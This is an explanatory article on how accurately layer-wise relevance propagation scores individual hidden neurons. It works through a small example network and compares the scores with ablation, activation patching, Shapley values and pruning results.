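# How accurately layer-wise relevance propagation scores individual neurons, and how its scores have been improved

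## What does layer-wise relevance propagation say about a single neuron?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining a neural network's output for a particular input. It divides the output value among the neurons in the layer below, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons in the next layer down, and so on until the whole value is distributed over the inputs. In an image classifier the inputs are pixels, and the result is usually a heatmap that colours each pixel by how much it contributed to the output. LRP was developed to produce these heatmaps, but it also has to score every neuron along the way, and researchers have since used those scores too.

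### Neurons, layers and logits

A neuron takes numbers from the neurons before it, multiplies each by a weight set during training, and adds up the products, usually together with a constant called the bias. The sum is the neuron's pre-activation. A nonlinear function then converts the pre-activation into the activation, which is the neuron's output. A very common choice is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and the neurons in layers between the input and the output are called hidden neurons.

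A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. LRP normally starts from a single logit, before the softmax. In *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, Samek, Arras and colleagues use the example of a photograph of a rooster, for which the starting value is the logit for "rooster". A user can start from another class's logit instead to find what in the photograph supports that class.

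### The basic rule

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP and defined it by constraints. Each connection carries a message backward from a neuron to one of the neurons that feed it. A neuron's relevance is the sum of the messages it receives from above, and the messages it sends down must add up to that same relevance. The output neuron has nothing above it, so its relevance is the output itself. If this holds at every neuron, the relevances in each layer add up to the output, a property called conservation.

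The simplest formula that Bach and colleagues give for the messages, which later papers call LRP-0, divides a neuron's relevance in proportion to what each lower neuron contributed to its pre-activation:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_j w_{jk}}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}}\,R_k$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of the lower neuron $j$, $w_{jk}$ is the weight from $j$ to the upper neuron $k$, and $R_k$ is the relevance already assigned to $k$. The numerator is the contribution of $j$ to $k$. The denominator is the sum of all contributions to $k$, which equals the pre-activation of $k$ if $k$ has no bias.

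Samek and colleagues explain why the numerator multiplies a neuron's activation by its weight. A strongly active neuron encodes something present in the input, so it should get more relevance than a silent one. But a feature can be present and irrelevant to the task, so the weight has to count too. The formula does not include the activation function, which Bach and colleagues regard as an advantage because the rule then works even for functions without a derivative. ReLU affects the scores only through the activations it has already produced, not through those it would have produced from slightly different inputs.

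A small network with no biases illustrates the rule. Three neurons, A1, A2 and A3, have activations 1, 2 and 1 and feed two ReLU neurons, B1 and B2. B1 has weights 3, −1 and −0.9, so its pre-activation is 3 − 2 − 0.9 = 0.1. B2 has weights 0, 1 and 1, so its pre-activation is 0 + 2 + 1 = 3. Both are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output is (10 × B1) + B2 = 1 + 3 = 4.

The output of 4 consists of 1 from B1 and 3 from B2, and these are their relevances. Getting from there to the A neurons takes four computing steps:

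1. A forward sum adds up the contributions to each upper neuron, giving 0.1 for B1 and 3 for B2.
2. A division of each upper neuron's relevance by its sum gives 1/0.1 = 10 for B1 and 3/3 = 1 for B2.
3. A backward sum multiplies those quotients by the connecting weights and adds the results for each lower neuron: 3 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 30 for A1, −1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = −9 for A2, and −0.9 × 10 + 1 × 1 = −8 for A3.
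4. A product with the activations gives the relevances: 1 × 30 = 30, 2 × (−9) = −18 and 1 × (−8) = −8.

Message by message, the same calculation looks like this:

| | from B1 | from B2 | relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| A2 | −20 | 2 | −18 |
| A3 | −9 | 1 | −8 |
| sum | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The columns add up as they should, but it is odd that A1 has 30 units of relevance when the output is only 4. B1 received only one unit of relevance but passed back 30 in one direction and a total of −29 in the other two, because the rule divided by 0.1. Bach and colleagues noted that messages can grow without limit when the denominator is small, and proposed a variant with a stabilizing constant.

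The rule is meant to produce these negative numbers. A2 and A3 lower B1 while B1's inputs as a whole raise it, and the rule reverses the sign of the relevance sent to a neuron whose contribution opposes the total. The sign also depends on how B1 affects the output. If B1 entered the output with a weight of −10 instead of 10, its own relevance would be −1, and A1 would get −30 because it raises B1.

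*Playing the network backward (2026)* describes relevance as conserved except for the share that biases and stabilizers absorb. When the rule includes a bias $b$ in the pre-activation $z$, a neuron passes on the fraction $1 - b/z$ of its relevance. A neuron whose inputs contribute 2 and whose bias contributes 1 therefore passes on two thirds. The example network loses no relevance in this way, so biases don't cause any of the problems that follow.

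### What conservation leaves open

The scores of A1, A2 and A3 must sum to 4, which gives one equation in three unknowns. The constraints on messages are only slightly stricter. B1's three messages must sum to 1 and B2's three must sum to 3, which gives two equations in six unknowns. If we added a million to B1's message to A1 and subtracted a million from its message to A2, conservation would still hold.

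Bach and colleagues write that under their constraints "different algorithms with different resulting solutions may be admissible", and they give an example of an unrealistic one. It divides a linear classifier's output among the inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each input's term. The scores add up to the correct total, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, as if every pixel of an image were evidence for the class. For many classification problems, that is unrealistic. The table below applies this split to the two B neurons of the example, along with an even cruder split that gives every A neuron an equal part.

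| How B1 and B2 divide their relevance | A1 | A2 | A3 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to contribution (LRP-0) | 30 | −18 | −8 | 4 |
| In proportion to absolute size of contribution | 0.51 | 2.34 | 1.15 | 4 |
| Equally | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4 |

A1's relevance score can be an eighth of the output (in the middle row), a third of it, or as much as seven and a half times it, and conservation doesn't determine which score is right.

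Further constraints narrow the choice of scores less than one might hope. Bach and colleagues suggest that where an upper neuron's relevance and summed input are both positive, a lower neuron with a larger positive contribution should get a larger share of the relevance. For B2, this means that A2, which contributes 2, may not get less than A3, which contributes 1. The constraint has no effect on B1, because only A1 contributes positively to it. So the absolute-size split also satisfies this constraint, even though its scores match those of LRP-0 only in their sum.

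This freedom also exists outside contrived splits. According to *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026), most existing LRP rules satisfy the same normalization condition on how relevance passes from one layer to the next, but they weight the contributions differently. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016), Samek, Montavon and colleagues say that a good decomposition in practice needs criteria besides conservation, including the relation between a pixel's score and the effect of its activation on the output. Conservation does not require this relation, though the scores may still have it.

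### Two readings of a score

There are two things one might take A1's score of 30 to mean.

A neuron's score might be its share of a flow. LRP sends the output backward through the connections, and A1's score of 30 is the net amount that passes through it. *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing (2026)* defines this exactly. A walk is a chain of neurons with one from each layer, and its relevance is the output relevance times the product of the fractions along the chain. A neuron's relevance is the sum over all walks through it, which equals its standard LRP score. For instance, two walks pass through A2. The one through B1 carries −20 and the one through B2 carries 2, so A2's score is −18. On this reading, a correctly computed score cannot be wrong, because it only describes how the chosen rule distributed the output, and a different rule would have distributed it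 differently.

Or it might be the effect of the neuron's presence: how much of the output is there because A1 is active. This is a claim about the network and can be false. Here it is false, since without A1 the pre-activation of B1 would be −2.9, ReLU would turn that into 0, and the output would drop from 4 to 3. The score is 30 and the effect is 1. (One has to settle what "without" means before measuring anything. Setting the activation to zero, known as ablation, is one answer, and averaging over many combinations of present and absent neurons, as the Shapley value does, is another.)

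The two readings are easy to confuse because they agree in a linear model without a bias. The output of such a model is a sum of terms, each an input times its weight. LRP assigns each input its own term, and setting an input to zero removes exactly that term from the output. People then apply this intuition to networks where it no longer holds. The literature encourages this to some extent. Bach and colleagues describe relevance as a local contribution to the prediction, and they want positive values to mark evidence for the class and negative values evidence against it. Samek and colleagues, in their chapter on convolutional and recurrent networks, expect that if an explanation is faithful, disturbing the features it marks as relevant will harm the prediction. Both descriptions make it natural to expect the prediction to change when a relevant feature is removed.

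*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, distinguishes attribution from causal effect. It defines attribution as the decomposition of a single prediction into contributions, and a causal effect as the change that would follow from an outside intervention. Most attribution methods measure causal effects only under assumptions that their users rarely state. The survey is about input features, where an intervention raises difficult questions about how the data were generated. Hidden neurons are easier to intervene on, because anyone who has the network's weights can set an activation to zero, rerun the rest of the network and compare the neuron's score with the change in the output.

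Both readings differ from sensitivity, which is how much the output reacts to a very small change. For a photograph of a scooter, Samek and colleagues (2016) reported high sensitivity in stretches of empty street, where adding something like a motorbike would raise the score for the class. LRP instead assigned relevance to the scooter-like structures that were actually there. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression (2026)*, which tests several attribution methods on a standard chaotic system, makes the same distinction, describing LRP as better suited to auditing which variables a model relies on than to diagnosing how unstable the system is, because LRP redistributes the prediction itself.

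### Why hidden neurons are the harder case

The gap between flow and effect often matters little for a heatmap. Suppose that A1, A2 and A3 all take input from a single pixel of brightness 1, through weights 1, 2 and 1, which gives the same activations as in the example. Each neuron passes all its relevance to the pixel, which scores 30 − 18 − 8 = 4. Blacking out the pixel lowers the output from 4 to 0. The pixel's score is therefore correct as a measure of both flow and effect, even though one of the neuron scores added to get it is thirty times too large.

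Real images are messier than this, but neurons in an image classifier do take input from overlapping patches, and large shares of opposite sign can partly cancel as relevance is passed down to the pixels. The cancellation is far from complete. Samek and colleagues find LRP-0 heatmaps of deep networks noisy and acknowledge that the positive or negative effect of each pixel can be hard to identify. They therefore let the explanation assign relevance to a group of pixels together, which is reasonable for a heatmap because people look at regions anyway. In 2016, Samek and colleagues similarly added up relevance inside and outside the box around an object, for the 20 categories of a standard image collection. Most of the relevance for aeroplanes and sheep fell inside the box, while the surroundings mattered much more for chairs and sofas. A few wrongly scored pixels would hardly affect such a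 comparison.

People who look up a hidden neuron's score generally want to do something with that particular neuron, and there may be no surrounding region they can use instead. Errors that would cancel in a sum over its neighbours therefore remain in the score.

Pruning is the clearest example. To make a network smaller, an engineer deletes neurons it can do without, and so needs a score that is close to zero when deleting a neuron would change little. LRP scores every neuron with about as much computation as one backward pass, which is much faster in a large network than testing each neuron by deletion. But a neuron's share of the relevance flow doesn't reliably indicate what deleting it would do. A score of 30 would lead the engineer to keep A1, even though deleting it lowers the output by only 1.

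Researchers also use relevance to look for the concept channels that a decision depended on. A channel is a set of neurons in an image network that apply the same weights at different positions, and some channels respond to something a person can name, such as fur or a wheel. Adding up relevance over the positions in a channel removes some of the noise, but if all the channel's neurons are in A1's situation, the total will still be inflated. Such a total is a valid measure of where the relevance went, but it doesn't show that the network needed the fur to recognise the animal.

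The requirements for a neuron's score are strictest when the goal is to find the neurons behind a behaviour, such as those that let a language model recall a fact or make a verb agree with its subject. Researchers usually want to switch these neurons off or alter them, so the score must measure the effect of the neuron's presence.

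## How can a neuron's score be checked?

The true contribution of each neuron in a network isn't known, so anyone checking a relevance score has to compare it with something measurable. Several measures are possible, and they give different results even for A1, A2 and A3.

### Ablation

The most direct check is to set the neuron's activation to zero and rerun the later layers. The neuron's effect is the original output minus the new one, so a positive effect means the neuron was raising the output.

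In the example, the output is 4 with no neuron removed. Without A1, B1 switches off and the output is 3. Without A2, B1's pre-activation rises to 2.1 and B2's falls to 1, so the output is 21 + 1 = 22. Without A3, the pre-activations are 1 and 2, and the output is 12. Subtracting each of these outputs from 4 gives effects of 1, −18 and −8 for A1, A2 and A3, while their LRP-0 scores were 30, −18 and −8. The scores for A2 and A3 are right, but A1's is thirty times too large because LRP-0 doesn't account for B1 switching off.

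The ablation effects add up to −25, but the LRP scores have to add up to 4, so no rule that conserves relevance could match all three effects. If A2 and A3 get their correct values, A1 has to get 30.

Zero is also only one possible replacement. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its activation on another randomly chosen input. Suppose A1 averages 1.5. With 1.5 in place of 1, B1's pre-activation becomes 1.6 and the output 19, so A1's effect is now −15 instead of 1. Both effects are correct, because A1's actual activation gives a slightly higher output than zero would but a much lower output than its average would. Zero ablation is the closest counterpart to LRP-0, which measures contributions from zero, as activation times weight.

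Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. They take two prompts that call for opposite answers and define the dose of a replacement value $v$ as

$$\lambda=\frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint between the neuron's activations on the two prompts and $\Delta$ is the second activation minus the first. Leaving the neuron alone is a dose of +1, giving it the other prompt's activation is −1, and the midpoint is 0. If A1 has activation 1 on our input and 2 on a partner input, replacing it with 1.5 is a dose of 0. Replacing it with zero is a dose of +3. Zero ablation then moves A1 further away from the partner than it was to begin with, so it exaggerates the difference between the two inputs when one might have expected it to erase the difference. The dose also varies from input to input, and an average of zero-ablation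 effects mixes them all.

Large changes to a neuron's activation may also make the check less reliable. If a neuron is never silent in normal use, silencing it gives the later layers a combination of activations that did not occur in training, so their response may be weak evidence of how the network normally works. Mean and resampled values are more ordinary on their own, but they can still be inconsistent with the activations around them.

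### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement from a second input that the experimenter has chosen for a reason, often one that differs from the first in a single respect. One runs the second input and records the neuron's activation, reruns the first input with that activation in place of the neuron's own, and measures how the output changes. (Attribution patching is a cheaper estimate of the same change from gradients.)

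With the partner input above, patching sets A1 to 2, so B1's pre-activation becomes 3.1 and the output goes from 4 to 34. Patching measures only the effect of changing a neuron's activation from its value on one input to its value on the other. If A1 had been 1 on both inputs, patching it would have changed nothing, however much each output depended on it.

Khemais (2026) proves this in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* for an idealised network in which each component adds a term to a sum and the sign of a linear readout decides the answer. Patching a component moves the readout in proportion to how much the component's contribution differs between the two inputs, while ablating it moves the readout in proportion to its contribution on the input under test, and neither quantity limits the other.

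Khemais argues that redundancy makes patching overstate a component's importance and ablation understate it, and constructs matched inputs on which the two methods disagree in this way. For example, two components might each contribute −1 on one input and 2 on another, with the sign of their sum determining the answer. On the first input the sum is −2. Ablating either component leaves −1, so the answer stays the same, and a researcher who only ablates would conclude that neither component matters much. Patching in either component's value from the second input gives 2 − 1 = 1, which flips the answer, so a researcher who only patches would conclude that each component controls the answer by itself.

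The theorem assumes that removing one component leaves the others unchanged. Real networks break this assumption. In tests on small transformers, Khemais found that the idealised model predicted an edited network less well the more the components interacted, with a rank correlation of −0.83 over 39 ablations. I don't expect the exact formulas to hold for a network like ours, where deleting A1 switches B1 off, but the distinction still applies. LRP-0 explains one output without using a second input, so a mismatch with patching is weaker evidence against its scores than a mismatch with ablation.

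### Shapley values

Ablation tests A1 only in the company of A2 and A3, and those two are the reason B1 is so close to switching off. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, tests a neuron in every company. Start with all three neurons at zero, switch them on one at a time, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. Then average over all possible orders. The example needs eight runs of the network:

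| Neurons switched on | Output |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| A1 | 30 |
| A2 | 2 |
| A3 | 1 |
| A1, A2 | 12 |
| A1, A3 | 22 |
| A2, A3 | 3 |
| all | 4 |

A1 comes first in two of the six orders and adds 30 each time. It adds 10 when it follows A2 alone and 21 when it follows A3 alone. In the two orders where it comes last, it adds 1 each time. Its average is 93/6 = 15.5. The same calculation gives −8 for A2 and −3.5 for A3.

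These values add up to 4, as LRP scores do, so the conflict between ablation and conservation does not arise here. They also make A1's score of 30 look more reasonable, since A1 adds 30 when nothing opposes it. But 30 is still nearly twice A1's average contribution over all circumstances, and LRP-0's scores for A2 and A3, which were perfect by the ablation test, are now off by a factor of more than two.

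The right standard depends on the purpose. Someone about to delete A1 from an otherwise intact network needs the score of 1, while 15.5 is easier to justify for dividing credit for the output among the neurons. Scores like 15.5 are hard to compute because each added neuron doubles the number of combinations. A layer of 1,000 neurons has more than $10^{300}$, so one can only sample a few orders at random. Most of those combinations also leave out a large part of the network, which makes the problem of unfamiliar states worse than it is for single ablations.

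### Measuring agreement

After choosing a standard, we still need a number that measures how well a set of scores matches it. Here are four sets of scores for A1, A2 and A3, compared with their ablation effects of 1, −18 and −8. The third set is the split in proportion to absolute size.

| Scores | Pearson correlation | Rank correlation, with signs | Rank correlation, by size | Sum of squared errors |
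|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0: 30, −18, −8 | 0.94 | 1 | −0.5 | 841 |
| Shapley: 15.5, −8, −3.5 | 0.93 | 1 | −0.5 | 330.5 |
| Absolute-size split: 0.51, 2.34, 1.15 | −0.99 | −1 | 1 | 498 |
| Zero for every neuron | undefined | undefined | undefined | 389 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists follow a rising straight line. Multiplying every score by ten or adding a hundred to each leaves it unchanged, so it can't detect an inflation that all neurons share. It can also remain at 0.94 despite a thirtyfold error in A1's score, because A1 already has the highest effect of the three neurons and overstating it moves it further in the same direction. With only three neurons, two unrelated lists of normally distributed numbers would reach that correlation about one time in nine. Such a chance match is not a concern in larger layers, but a few neurons with very large values can then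 determine the correlation while thousands of others go unchecked.

Rank correlation (usually Spearman's) replaces each score with its rank. LRP-0 and ablation both rank A1 highest and A2 lowest, so they agree perfectly, and they still would if A1's score were a million. If the signs are ignored, however, LRP-0 orders the neurons A1, A2, A3 from largest to smallest, while ablation orders them A2, A3, A1. An engineer who wants to delete the neurons with the least effect needs this unsigned order, and here LRP-0 agrees with ablation less than a random order would on average.

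A top-k test takes the k highest-scoring neurons from each list and counts how many appear in both. For k = 1, LRP-0 and ablation agree on A1 if neurons are ranked by signed score, but disagree (A1 against A2) if they are ranked by absolute value. The test suits people who are looking for a few neurons to study. It doesn't measure agreement on the order within the top k or on the neurons outside it.

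Squared error is the only one of these measures that shows A1's inflation directly, as $29^2 = 841$. But a single large miss can outweigh an otherwise correct pattern of scores. Giving every neuron a score of zero produces an error of 389, less than half that of LRP-0, and even the absolute-size split has a lower error than LRP-0, although it gets the signs of A2 and A3 wrong. I would want to see both a correlation and an error, preferably with the scores plotted against the measured effects.

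### Pruning in order of relevance

Testing neurons one at a time takes one run per neuron and input. A pruning curve takes less computation. Researchers score all the neurons, usually averaging over a set of reference inputs, then repeatedly delete those with the lowest scores and measure the network's accuracy. If the scores are any good, accuracy should fall more slowly than when neurons are deleted at random.

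In the example, deleting the neurons with scores closest to zero first removes A3, then A2, then A1, and the output goes from 4 to 12, then 30, then 0. Deleting the neurons with ablation effects smallest in magnitude first removes A1, then A3, then A2, and the output goes from 4 to 3, then 2, then 0. The curve therefore exposes the error in A1's score.

The first large test of LRP's neuron scores used them for pruning. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom, Seegerer and colleagues (2019) used a variant of LRP that passes relevance only along positive contributions. They began with small networks trained to classify points in a plane, each with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. They deleted 1,000 of the 3,000 hidden neurons at once and repeated this fifty times with different reference points. With five or more reference points per class, LRP preserved accuracy on the training data better than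 three other criteria: the size of the weights, the gradient, and a Taylor criterion that uses derivatives to estimate how much each deletion would change the loss.

They then pruned image classifiers, removing 5% of the filters at a time (a filter is the set of weights that produces one channel) and retraining after each step. ResNet-50 classified photographs of scenes with 88.3% accuracy before pruning. With 55% of its filters gone, its accuracy was 85.4% when they used LRP to choose which filters to remove and 78.7% to 80.3% when they used the other criteria. On the older VGG-16, LRP led the next best criterion by only about one point. Retraining lets a network recover from bad deletions, so small gaps are expected. LRP led by much more when they didn't retrain and computed the scores from ten images from each of three classes. On ResNet-18, it was up to 48.3 points ahead of weight size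 and up to 61.8 points ahead of the Taylor criterion.

These are good results for LRP as a pruning tool, but weaker evidence that its individual scores are accurate. In the small networks, Yeom and colleagues compared the first 250 neurons removed when pruning by LRP with the first 250 removed when pruning by weight size. The two sets shared between 0.2% and 9.8% of their neurons, depending on the task, while about 8% would be expected from random selection. Both criteria still preserved the network's decisions well. If two almost entirely different sets of neurons are both safe to remove, passing the test doesn't show that a method has singled out the unimportant ones.

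The same experiment shows how much the choice of agreement measure matters. When Yeom and colleagues changed the reference points, the neurons at the top and bottom of LRP's ranking stayed largely the same, with overlaps of 79% to 95%, but the rank correlation between the complete orderings was only about 0.15. They attributed the low correlation to minor local changes in the order. That seems doubtful to me, because minor changes would have left the correlation close to 1.

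Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning By Explaining Revisited*, tested whether better LRP settings would give better curves. They searched over propagation rules for different parts of a network and measured accuracy without retraining at twenty pruning rates from 0% to 95%. The table gives the average accuracy over those rates for a task with three image classes and ten reference images per class. "Heatmap LRP" is a combination of rules that others had found faithful for input heatmaps, and integrated gradients averages gradients between a blank input and the real one. ViT is a vision transformer, whose attention heads move information between image patches.

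| Parts removed | Tuned LRP | Heatmap LRP | Yeom's LRP | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 filters | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| ResNet-18 filters | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 filters | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| ViT neurons in linear layers | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| ViT attention heads | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

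The first column has an advantage because Hatefi and colleagues chose its settings to maximise this average. But the untuned versions also beat random deletion everywhere except in the bottom row, where Yeom's rule falls slightly below it. Removing components with relevance near zero first, and keeping strongly negative ones, gave the highest pruning rates. The results also depend on the task being easy. When the convolutional networks had to distinguish all 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they tolerated the loss of only a few percent of their parameters. In 2025 the same group extended the approach to language models in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*.

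A more recent comparison, *C-SWAP* (Bauvin, Baret and Ahmad, 2025), was much less favourable to LRP. It also pruned without retraining, and summarised each curve by the area under it. On ResNet-18 with small images, ranking by LRP scored 65.6 and random deletion scored 25.0. On ResNet-50 with ten ImageNet classes, LRP scored 18.2, below random deletion's 30.8. Bauvin and colleagues suggest that some attribution methods are too specific to one class to rank neurons for a whole network. They also removed structures physically, which in networks with shortcut connections means removing linked weights elsewhere, and they counted parameters, whereas Hatefi and colleagues counted filters. Any of these differences might explain why LRP did well on ResNet-50 in Hatefi and colleagues' study but badly in this one.

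In *C-SWAP*, Bauvin and colleagues ablated each neuron by cutting its outgoing connections and measured the change in the probability of the correct class. When they measured every neuron's effect in the intact network and then deleted neurons in that order, the result was 49.5 on ResNet-18, well below LRP, and 42.3 on ResNet-50. The results rose to 72.1 and 80.3 when they worked backward from the output layer and deleted each dispensable neuron before testing the next. So measured single-neuron effects can do worse than LRP in a pruning test. A pruning test measures how well scores predict what happens after many deletions, and effects measured in the intact network need not predict that.

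The example has the same problem. After A1 is removed, B1 is inactive, and recomputing LRP-0 changes A2's relevance from −18 to 2 and A3's from −8 to 1. *An accuracy-aware extension to LRP-based pruning for CNNs* (2025) raises this objection to methods that rank filters by relevance once and then delete them in that order.

The choice of what to measure after pruning can matter as much as the pruning order. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports that pruning by one natural choice of attribution target ruined the models' reasoning accuracy. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, barely changed, so a perplexity curve would not have shown the damage.

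### Redundancy and compensation

Suppose two neurons are both active and either one is enough to produce an output of 1. Ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, but ablating both takes the output to 0. A score of 0.5 for each, which is also the Shapley value, would look like an error in a test that ablates one neuron at a time. Some tests score pairs because the effect only appears when both neurons are removed together.

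In large networks, the problem may extend well beyond pairs of neurons. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* finds that one cannot localise causal importance to groups smaller than about 100 neurons, because the effects of single neurons cancel. If that holds generally, checking a single neuron's score in such models partly means comparing it with noise.

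Compensation is a related difficulty. Researchers who ablate a component of a language model often find that later components change their behaviour and make up for part of the loss, so the measured effect is smaller than the component's own contribution. Ahmad and colleagues argue that later components already oppose the component before it is ablated, rather than switching on as a backup when it breaks. In four language models that judged whether statements were true, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. They varied the strength of an intervention on these neurons and measured how 81 later neurons and neuron-like directions responded. For 68 of them, the contribution changed roughly in proportion to the strength of the intervention, and 52 of those worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three strengths also predicted the contributions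 at intermediate strengths fairly well, explaining 65% to 91% of the variation depending on the model.

Suppose a neuron adds 5 to the output directly and also drives a later neuron that subtracts 3. Ablating the first neuron removes both contributions, so the output falls by 2 without any repair taking place. LRP-0 would follow both routes and also arrive at 5 − 3 = 2, provided that the later neuron has no other input. Scores computed on the intact network would, however, miss a backup that stays silent until something breaks. The finding therefore supports comparing LRP with ablation, but only within limits. Most of the evidence comes from the true-or-false task and from components whose weights linked them to words for truth and falsehood. Ahmad and colleagues also tested a known circuit for a different task in GPT-2 Small, an older language model. Seven of the ten attention heads that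 their intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven worked against the signal. The straight-line relation holds only for doses between +1 and −1, and the zero ablation of A1 at +3 would lie outside that range.

### Why a heatmap test is not enough

Most published tests of LRP concern pixels. They commonly alter an image's pixels in order of relevance and measure how quickly the prediction worsens. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, point out that the altered images may be unlike anything in the training data, which can make the network's response unreliable. They instead use about 140,000 questions about computer-generated scenes of geometric shapes. Each question determines which objects matter, so they can check whether the relevance falls on those objects without altering the image. This check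 doesn't extend to hidden neurons, because knowing which object matters doesn't tell us which neurons carry the information about it.

One also cannot infer the quality of the hidden scores from the pixel scores. In the earlier case where A1, A2 and A3 all take their input from one pixel, LRP-0, the absolute-size split and an equal split all give that pixel the correct score of 4, even though their hidden scores differ.

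The pruning results show the same thing in real networks. For the vision transformer, the combination of rules known to give faithful heatmaps scored 0.75 on neurons in linear layers, while the epsilon rule, a lightly stabilised version of LRP-0, scored 0.83. Hatefi and colleagues note that the epsilon rule gives noisy heatmaps in deep networks, but they suspect that the intermediate layers are less noisy and that summing relevance over a whole channel removes some of the remaining noise. If so, their test is better evidence about channels than about the single neurons inside them.

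## Why are the scores of individual neurons imprecise?

LRP-0 used the same formula for A1, A2 and A3, but it matched the ablation effects of A2 and A3 exactly and overstated A1's thirtyfold. Errors like this can have several causes, some of which appear only when the example has a bias or a different activation function.

### Cancellation

B1's inputs nearly cancel, summing to only 0.1. LRP-0 divides by this sum, so it turned B1's one unit of relevance into messages of 30, −20 and −9.

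Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, regard division by small sums as the main drawback of existing LRP methods. To demonstrate it, they trained a network with fully connected layers of 256, 128 and 10 neurons on handwritten digits from MNIST, modified to be 50 by 50 pixels with uneven grey backgrounds. The network classified 91% of the validation images correctly, but the pixels with the highest LRP-0 scores were not representative of what had contributed to its output. Nyiri and Gibaru call the results for VGG16, a much deeper network trained on photographs, "quite disappointing", and propose a rule that mostly avoids dividing by small sums.

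Nyiri and Gibaru's demonstration is weak evidence about hidden neurons. They show pictures of selected pixels and judge them by eye, and they don't separate the effect of the division from other sources of noise.

Dividing by a small sum also inflates the scores less than it seems to, because the neuron's relevance shrinks with the sum. If A3's weight to B1 were −0.99 instead of −0.9, the sum would fall to 0.01, a tenth of what it was, and A1 would get 300 times B1's relevance instead of 30 times. But B1 would then add only 0.1 to the output, so its relevance would also fall to a tenth, and A1 would still get 300 × 0.1 = 30. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) points out that the ratio of activation to pre-activation stays bounded near zero for ReLU, so the scores cannot grow without limit even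 if the rule has no stabiliser.

Relevance really explodes only if a neuron keeps a large relevance while the sum of its inputs shrinks. This can happen with the sigmoid activation function, which outputs 0.5 when its input is 0. At a pre-activation of 0.001, the ratio of activation to pre-activation is about 500. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP failed to produce meaningful scores in networks with sigmoid activations, and they suspect that such ratios concentrated the relevance on a few inputs. Relevance can also explode if the layer above uses a rule that ignores activations. For example, if B1 and B2 each got half of the output, B1's relevance would be 2 and A1 would get 60. With the weight of −0.99, A1 would get 465.

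In the original example, then, the small denominator is a symptom. Cancellation matters there because it leaves B1 only just active.

### Local linearity

In a ReLU network without biases, the LRP-0 score of every neuron $k$ is its activation times its gradient, $R_k=a_kg_k$. The gradient $g_k=\partial f/\partial a_k$ is the rate at which the network's output $f$ changes as the activation $a_k$ changes.

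It holds at the output, where the relevance is the output itself and the gradient is 1. Now suppose it holds in one layer. An active neuron $k$ in that layer has an activation equal to its pre-activation, so $a_k$ is also the denominator in LRP-0 and cancels:

$$R_j=\sum_k \frac{a_jw_{jk}}{a_k}\,a_kg_k=a_j\sum_k w_{jk}g_k=a_j\frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}$$

The sums include only active neurons, because inactive ones have no relevance and transmit no gradient. The last step uses the chain rule to extend the claim to the next layer down. In the example, the gradients for A1, A2 and A3 are 30, −9 and −8, the same numbers the backward sum produced when we first computed the scores.

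*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives an early proof that LRP with a negligible stabiliser is equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks. The proof also covers networks with biases if LRP's denominator includes them. Ancona and colleagues extended the analysis to other activation functions. They showed that LRP with a negligible stabiliser always multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of activation to pre-activation replaces the slope of each activation function. For ReLU, this ratio equals the slope. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion by another route and confirms it experimentally.

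The equivalence explains which scores are right. A ReLU network behaves like a linear function as long as no neuron switches on or off, and the inputs over which this holds form a linear piece. The gradient is constant within a piece, so multiplying it by the change in an activation gives the exact change in the output. Setting A2 to zero raises B1's pre-activation and lowers B2's, but both stay positive. The same is true when A3 is set to zero, so the scores of A2 and A3 are exact.

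A1 leaves its linear piece almost immediately:

| Activation of A1 | Pre-activation of B1 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 34 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 4 |
| 0.98 | 0.04 | 3.4 |
| 0.967 | 0 | 3 |
| 0.5 | −1.4 | 3 |
| 0 | −2.9 | 3 |

As A1 decreases from 1 to 0, the output falls at a rate of 30 for the first thirtieth of the distance and then stays flat, so it drops by 1 in total. The score of 30 would be right if the initial slope continued all the way to zero. The slope does continue when A1 increases, so patching A1 from 1 to 2 changed the output by exactly 30.

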